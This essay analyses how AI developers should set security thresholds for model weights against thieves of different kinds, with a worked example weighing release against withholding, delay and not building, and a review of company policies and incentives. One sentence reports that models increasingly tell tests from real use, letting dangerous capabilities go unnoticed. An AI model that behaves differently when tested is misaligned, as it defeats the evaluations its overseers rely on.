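Competition is a more general problem, and it was one of Anthropic's reasons for moving away from strict conditions in 2026. The company also argued that falling behind would make it less able to do safety research and benefit the public, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

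A rule that developers must be able to stop every attacker would forbid any model that a leading state badly wanted, because no company has shown that it can stop a state's highest-priority operations (OC5). Some people would welcome a halt to such models, but a developer that does not want one has to decide which attackers it could tolerate stealing the weights.

### Set the threshold by attacker

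Under this rule, a developer asks who could cause serious harm with a model and whether those people could get the weights. Withholding the weights can be worthwhile even if someone outside that group could steal them. Google used this reasoning when it recommended only moderate security for models that help people with modest resources make weapons.

Anthropic applied the rule more explicitly in 2025. Its ASL-3 security standard did not cover states that targeted the company, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could develop new attacks using unknown software flaws. Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. It expected to need the stricter ASL-4 once a model could substantially help a government's weapons programme.

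This approach avoids demanding protection that no company can provide, and it directs money toward defending against the attackers who matter most. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly propose guarding weights against terrorists but not superpowers.

The rule fails if the weights pass from an attacker the developer left out of its assessment to one it fears. For example, a state that would gain nothing from a model's knowledge of pathogens might steal the model for its hacking ability, then lose the copy to a criminal group. The developer therefore has to estimate both who could steal the weights and what would happen after a theft.

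A developer also has to know what its model can do, and this is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has trained a model and must either publish or withhold it. The following invented figures measure harms and benefits over one year on the same scale:

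- If non-state actors have the model, they cause harm of 100.
- If a rival state has it, the state causes harm of 40.
- Open release brings benefits of 60 beyond those of withholding.

Publication gives the model to both groups, so it causes harm of 140 and adds benefits of 60. Withholding is better if it avoids more than 60 of that harm.

Let *p* be the probability that the state steals withheld weights, and *q* the probability that other thieves do, giving non-state actors the model. Let *r* be the probability that a copy the state has stolen then reaches non-state actors. The state goes without the model with probability 1 − *p*. Non-state actors go without it only if the other thieves fail and no copy reaches them from the state. The harm that withholding avoids is therefore:

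40(1 − *p*) + 100(1 − *q*)(1 − *pr*)

With *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.1, the first part is 40 × 0.2 = 8, and the second is 100 × 0.98 × 0.92, or about 90. Withholding avoids about 98 of the 140, even though the state probably has the model.

| Situation | *p* | *r* | Harm avoided from the state | Harm avoided from non-state actors | Total avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
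| A stolen copy rarely spreads | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 90 | 98 | Withhold |
| A stolen copy always spreads | 0.8 | 1 | 8 | 20 | 28 | Release |
| A stolen copy always spreads, but security is better | 0.2 | 1 | 32 | 78 | 110 | Withhold |
| Only the state can do harm | 0.8 | – | 8 | 0 | 8 | Release |

If a stolen copy always spreads, reducing the chance of state theft from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the harm that withholding avoids from 28 to 110. Publication causes 140 in harm either way. Poor security therefore makes withholding less valuable but doesn't make release less harmful. At the higher theft rate, release is the better choice only because theft has made withholding less effective, and release still does 80 more harm than good.

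Withholding can be the better choice even when security is imperfect. If there is an 80% chance that the state steals the weights, withholding is better as long as the chance that the stolen copy spreads is below about 59%. If every stolen copy spreads, withholding is better as long as the chance of state theft is below about 57%.

Theft by ordinary criminals can also determine whether withholding is better than release. Suppose the state's copy rarely spreads, but the developer is so careless that other thieves succeed half the time instead of one time in fifty. Withholding then avoids only 54, and release is the better choice. So a developer that has given up on stopping states still has good reason to stop criminals.

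When only the state can do harm, release is the better choice even if security is perfect, because perfect security would avoid only 40 in harm, less than the 60 that openness adds. If openness added only 30, the choice would depend on security, and withholding would be better if the chance of theft were below 25%.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- **Harms add.** In practice, two attackers might hit the same targets, or a defence against one might also stop the other.
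- **Access lasts the full year.** A thief who succeeds in July can do only half a year's harm, so the example underrates withholding when thefts come later.
- **The two routes are independent.** A flaw that lets in the state might also let in criminals. This matters little here, because other thieves succeed so rarely that the total could change by only about 2.
- **Criminals do not supply the state.** If they sold it a copy, withholding would avoid less harm.

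The harm figures matter as much as the theft rates. If non-state actors would cause harm of 50 instead of 100, withholding would avoid harm of about 53 in the first row of the table, and release would be the better choice. Two people who agree about security can therefore still disagree about whether to release the weights.

A short lead over competitors reduces both the harm that withholding avoids and the benefit that publishing adds. Suppose a competitor publishes an equally good model after four months, and harms and benefits build up evenly over the year. If a stolen copy rarely spreads, withholding avoids harm of about 33, while publishing first adds benefits of only 20. Withholding is still better, but by 13 instead of 38, and the cost of security may not fall along with that advantage.

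### When not building is an option

So far the example has assumed that the model exists. To include the choice not to build it, suppose that a hosted model brings benefits of 50 and open release raises them to 110. The table shows the benefits minus the expected harm, assuming the state steals withheld weights with probability 0.8.

| Choice | A stolen copy rarely spreads | A stolen copy always spreads |
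|---|---|---|
| Build and withhold | 50 − 42 = 8 | 50 − 112 = −62 |
| Build and release | 110 − 140 = −30 | 110 − 140 = −30 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 |

If stolen copies rarely spread, the developer should build the model and withhold it, though the advantage is small. If they always spread, publishing is better than withholding but worse than not building. In that case, a developer that compared only publishing with withholding would publish the model and do net harm.

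Not building a useful model also means losing its benefits. If the hosted model's benefits were 120, publication would bring 180 in benefits and 140 in harm. Not building the model would then give up a net gain of 40, which might include medical research or better defences against hackers.

If the developer abstains, a competitor may build an equal model anyway. Suppose this happens with probability *b*, and the competitor hosts the model and guards it just as badly. If stolen copies always spread, the expected result is −62*b* for abstaining and −30 for publishing, so abstaining is better only if *b* is below about 48%.

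But the competitor's choices also matter. If the competitor would publish the model, abstaining is never worse than publishing, because at worst the model is published anyway. If the competitor would cut the chance of state theft to 0.2, its hosted model would do more good than harm, and the first developer should let it build the model instead. So a developer who argues that "someone else will build it" also needs to say how that company would guard or release the model.

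The calculation also leaves out timing and influence. A competitor might take another year to build a similar model, which would give defenders time to prepare but also delay the benefits. Other developers might follow one that abstains, or hurry if it builds.

Waiting is often more realistic than never building. Suppose six months of work would reduce the chance of theft by a state from 0.8 to 0.2. A developer that waited, then hosted the model for the other six months, would bring benefits of 25 and expected harm of about 15. The net gain for the year would be about 10, compared with a net loss of 30 from immediate publication. A developer can also train a less capable model in the meantime or leave hazardous material out of the training data.

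### Questions to answer before setting a threshold

A developer will not have exact probabilities, but it can answer the questions behind them.

The developer should assess how much the model would add to what each group that might get it can already do, including with models the group can download. It should assess each dangerous ability separately. A thief who takes the weights gets all of these abilities, so the most dangerous one should determine the level of security. The developer should be cautious when test results are uncertain. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it.

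To find out who can steal the weights, the developer should have skilled outsiders try to break in, because a list of security measures is not enough. The assessment should also cover insiders, research servers and copies in partners' data centres. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required independent tests and a record of how models would meet the standard on partners' systems.

**Would a stolen copy spread?** The chance of spread is the hardest probability to estimate, because no state is publicly known to have stolen a leading model. The developer can instead check whether its decision would change across the plausible range. In the worked example, it would withhold the model at any chance of spread between 5% and 50%, so it doesn't need a narrower estimate.

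The decision depends partly on how far ahead the developer is in the dangerous ability specifically. If others will soon publish models with that ability, withholding prevents little harm and openness adds little benefit. A long lead makes the decision matter more and gives better security time to reduce the risk.

**Can security improve in time?** The developer should compare when better protection will be ready with when the weights will need it, which may be during training. If the gap is a few months, the developer can wait. If it is several years, the developer should not build the model yet unless it has a temporary measure it can defend, such as running the model only on an isolated network.

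A developer should withhold a model that mainly helps terrorists if they cannot steal it and are unlikely to get a copy from a state. If everyone who could do serious harm with the model would probably get it even if it were withheld, the developer should compare publishing it with withholding it, delaying and not building it. Publication is easiest to justify when it would do more good than withholding even if security were perfect.

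### Weak security as an excuse

A rule that permits release when security is weak rewards developers for neglecting security. In the worked example, if stolen copies always spread, a careful developer that has reduced the chance of theft by a state to 0.2 should withhold the model. A careless developer with a chance of 0.8 can argue that publishing is better than withholding. The careless developer saves the money it would have spent on protection, and other people suffer the harm.

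This matters because some companies, including Meta, would like to publish anyway. The Hindustan Times editorial points out that NVIDIA can sell more chips if many small companies run their own models. Closed developers have interests too. The editorial notes that Anthropic's preferred remedies, including mandatory safety tests and controls on chips, favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. These interests do not make either side wrong, but they are a reason not to let a developer be the only judge of its own security.

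A strict rule against building models without adequate security can give a developer a reason to underestimate what its models can do. GovAI explains that passing a threshold under Anthropic's old policy could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had passed it. A developer may also neglect its defences if it profits from weak security. Outsiders therefore need to check both a developer's security and its claims about what its models can do.

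Competitors' weak security can also become an excuse for a developer to lower its own standards. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer without equivalent safeguards passed a threshold, or was about to, and seriously endangered the world. The company argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its requirements, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

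OpenAI's 2025 framework, quoted in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), sets stricter conditions than Google's rule, which allows a company merely to match the security of similar models. After confirming that a competitor had created such a situation, OpenAI could relax its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim. If every company had to keep stronger safeguards than the competitor it cited, they could not all cite one another to justify ever weaker protection.

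Conditions like these depend on who decides whether a company has met them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that if a developer's safety argument only has to convince the developer itself, it always can if the developer cares enough about the decision.

Two companies have proposed partial remedies. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires outside experts to review its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers must have no major conflicts of interest, see a version with few or no redactions, and publicly assess the company's reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review, but it was already running trials. Meta said in August 2026 that it would give its independent directors authority over the safety criteria for future releases, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Independent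 directors may restrain managers, but they still oversee a company that benefits from openness, and they could set the criteria without checking each model against them.

A reviewer could remove much of the incentive by asking what the developer would do if it had the best security it could reasonably have achieved. If it would then withhold the model, its own neglect should not count in favour of publication. It should have to improve its defences, wait or not build the model. No company can yet fix some weaknesses, such as exposure to a state's highest-priority operations. Because the developer did not create these by saving money, it can fairly count them when it estimates what withholding would achieve, provided it also considers delay and not building.
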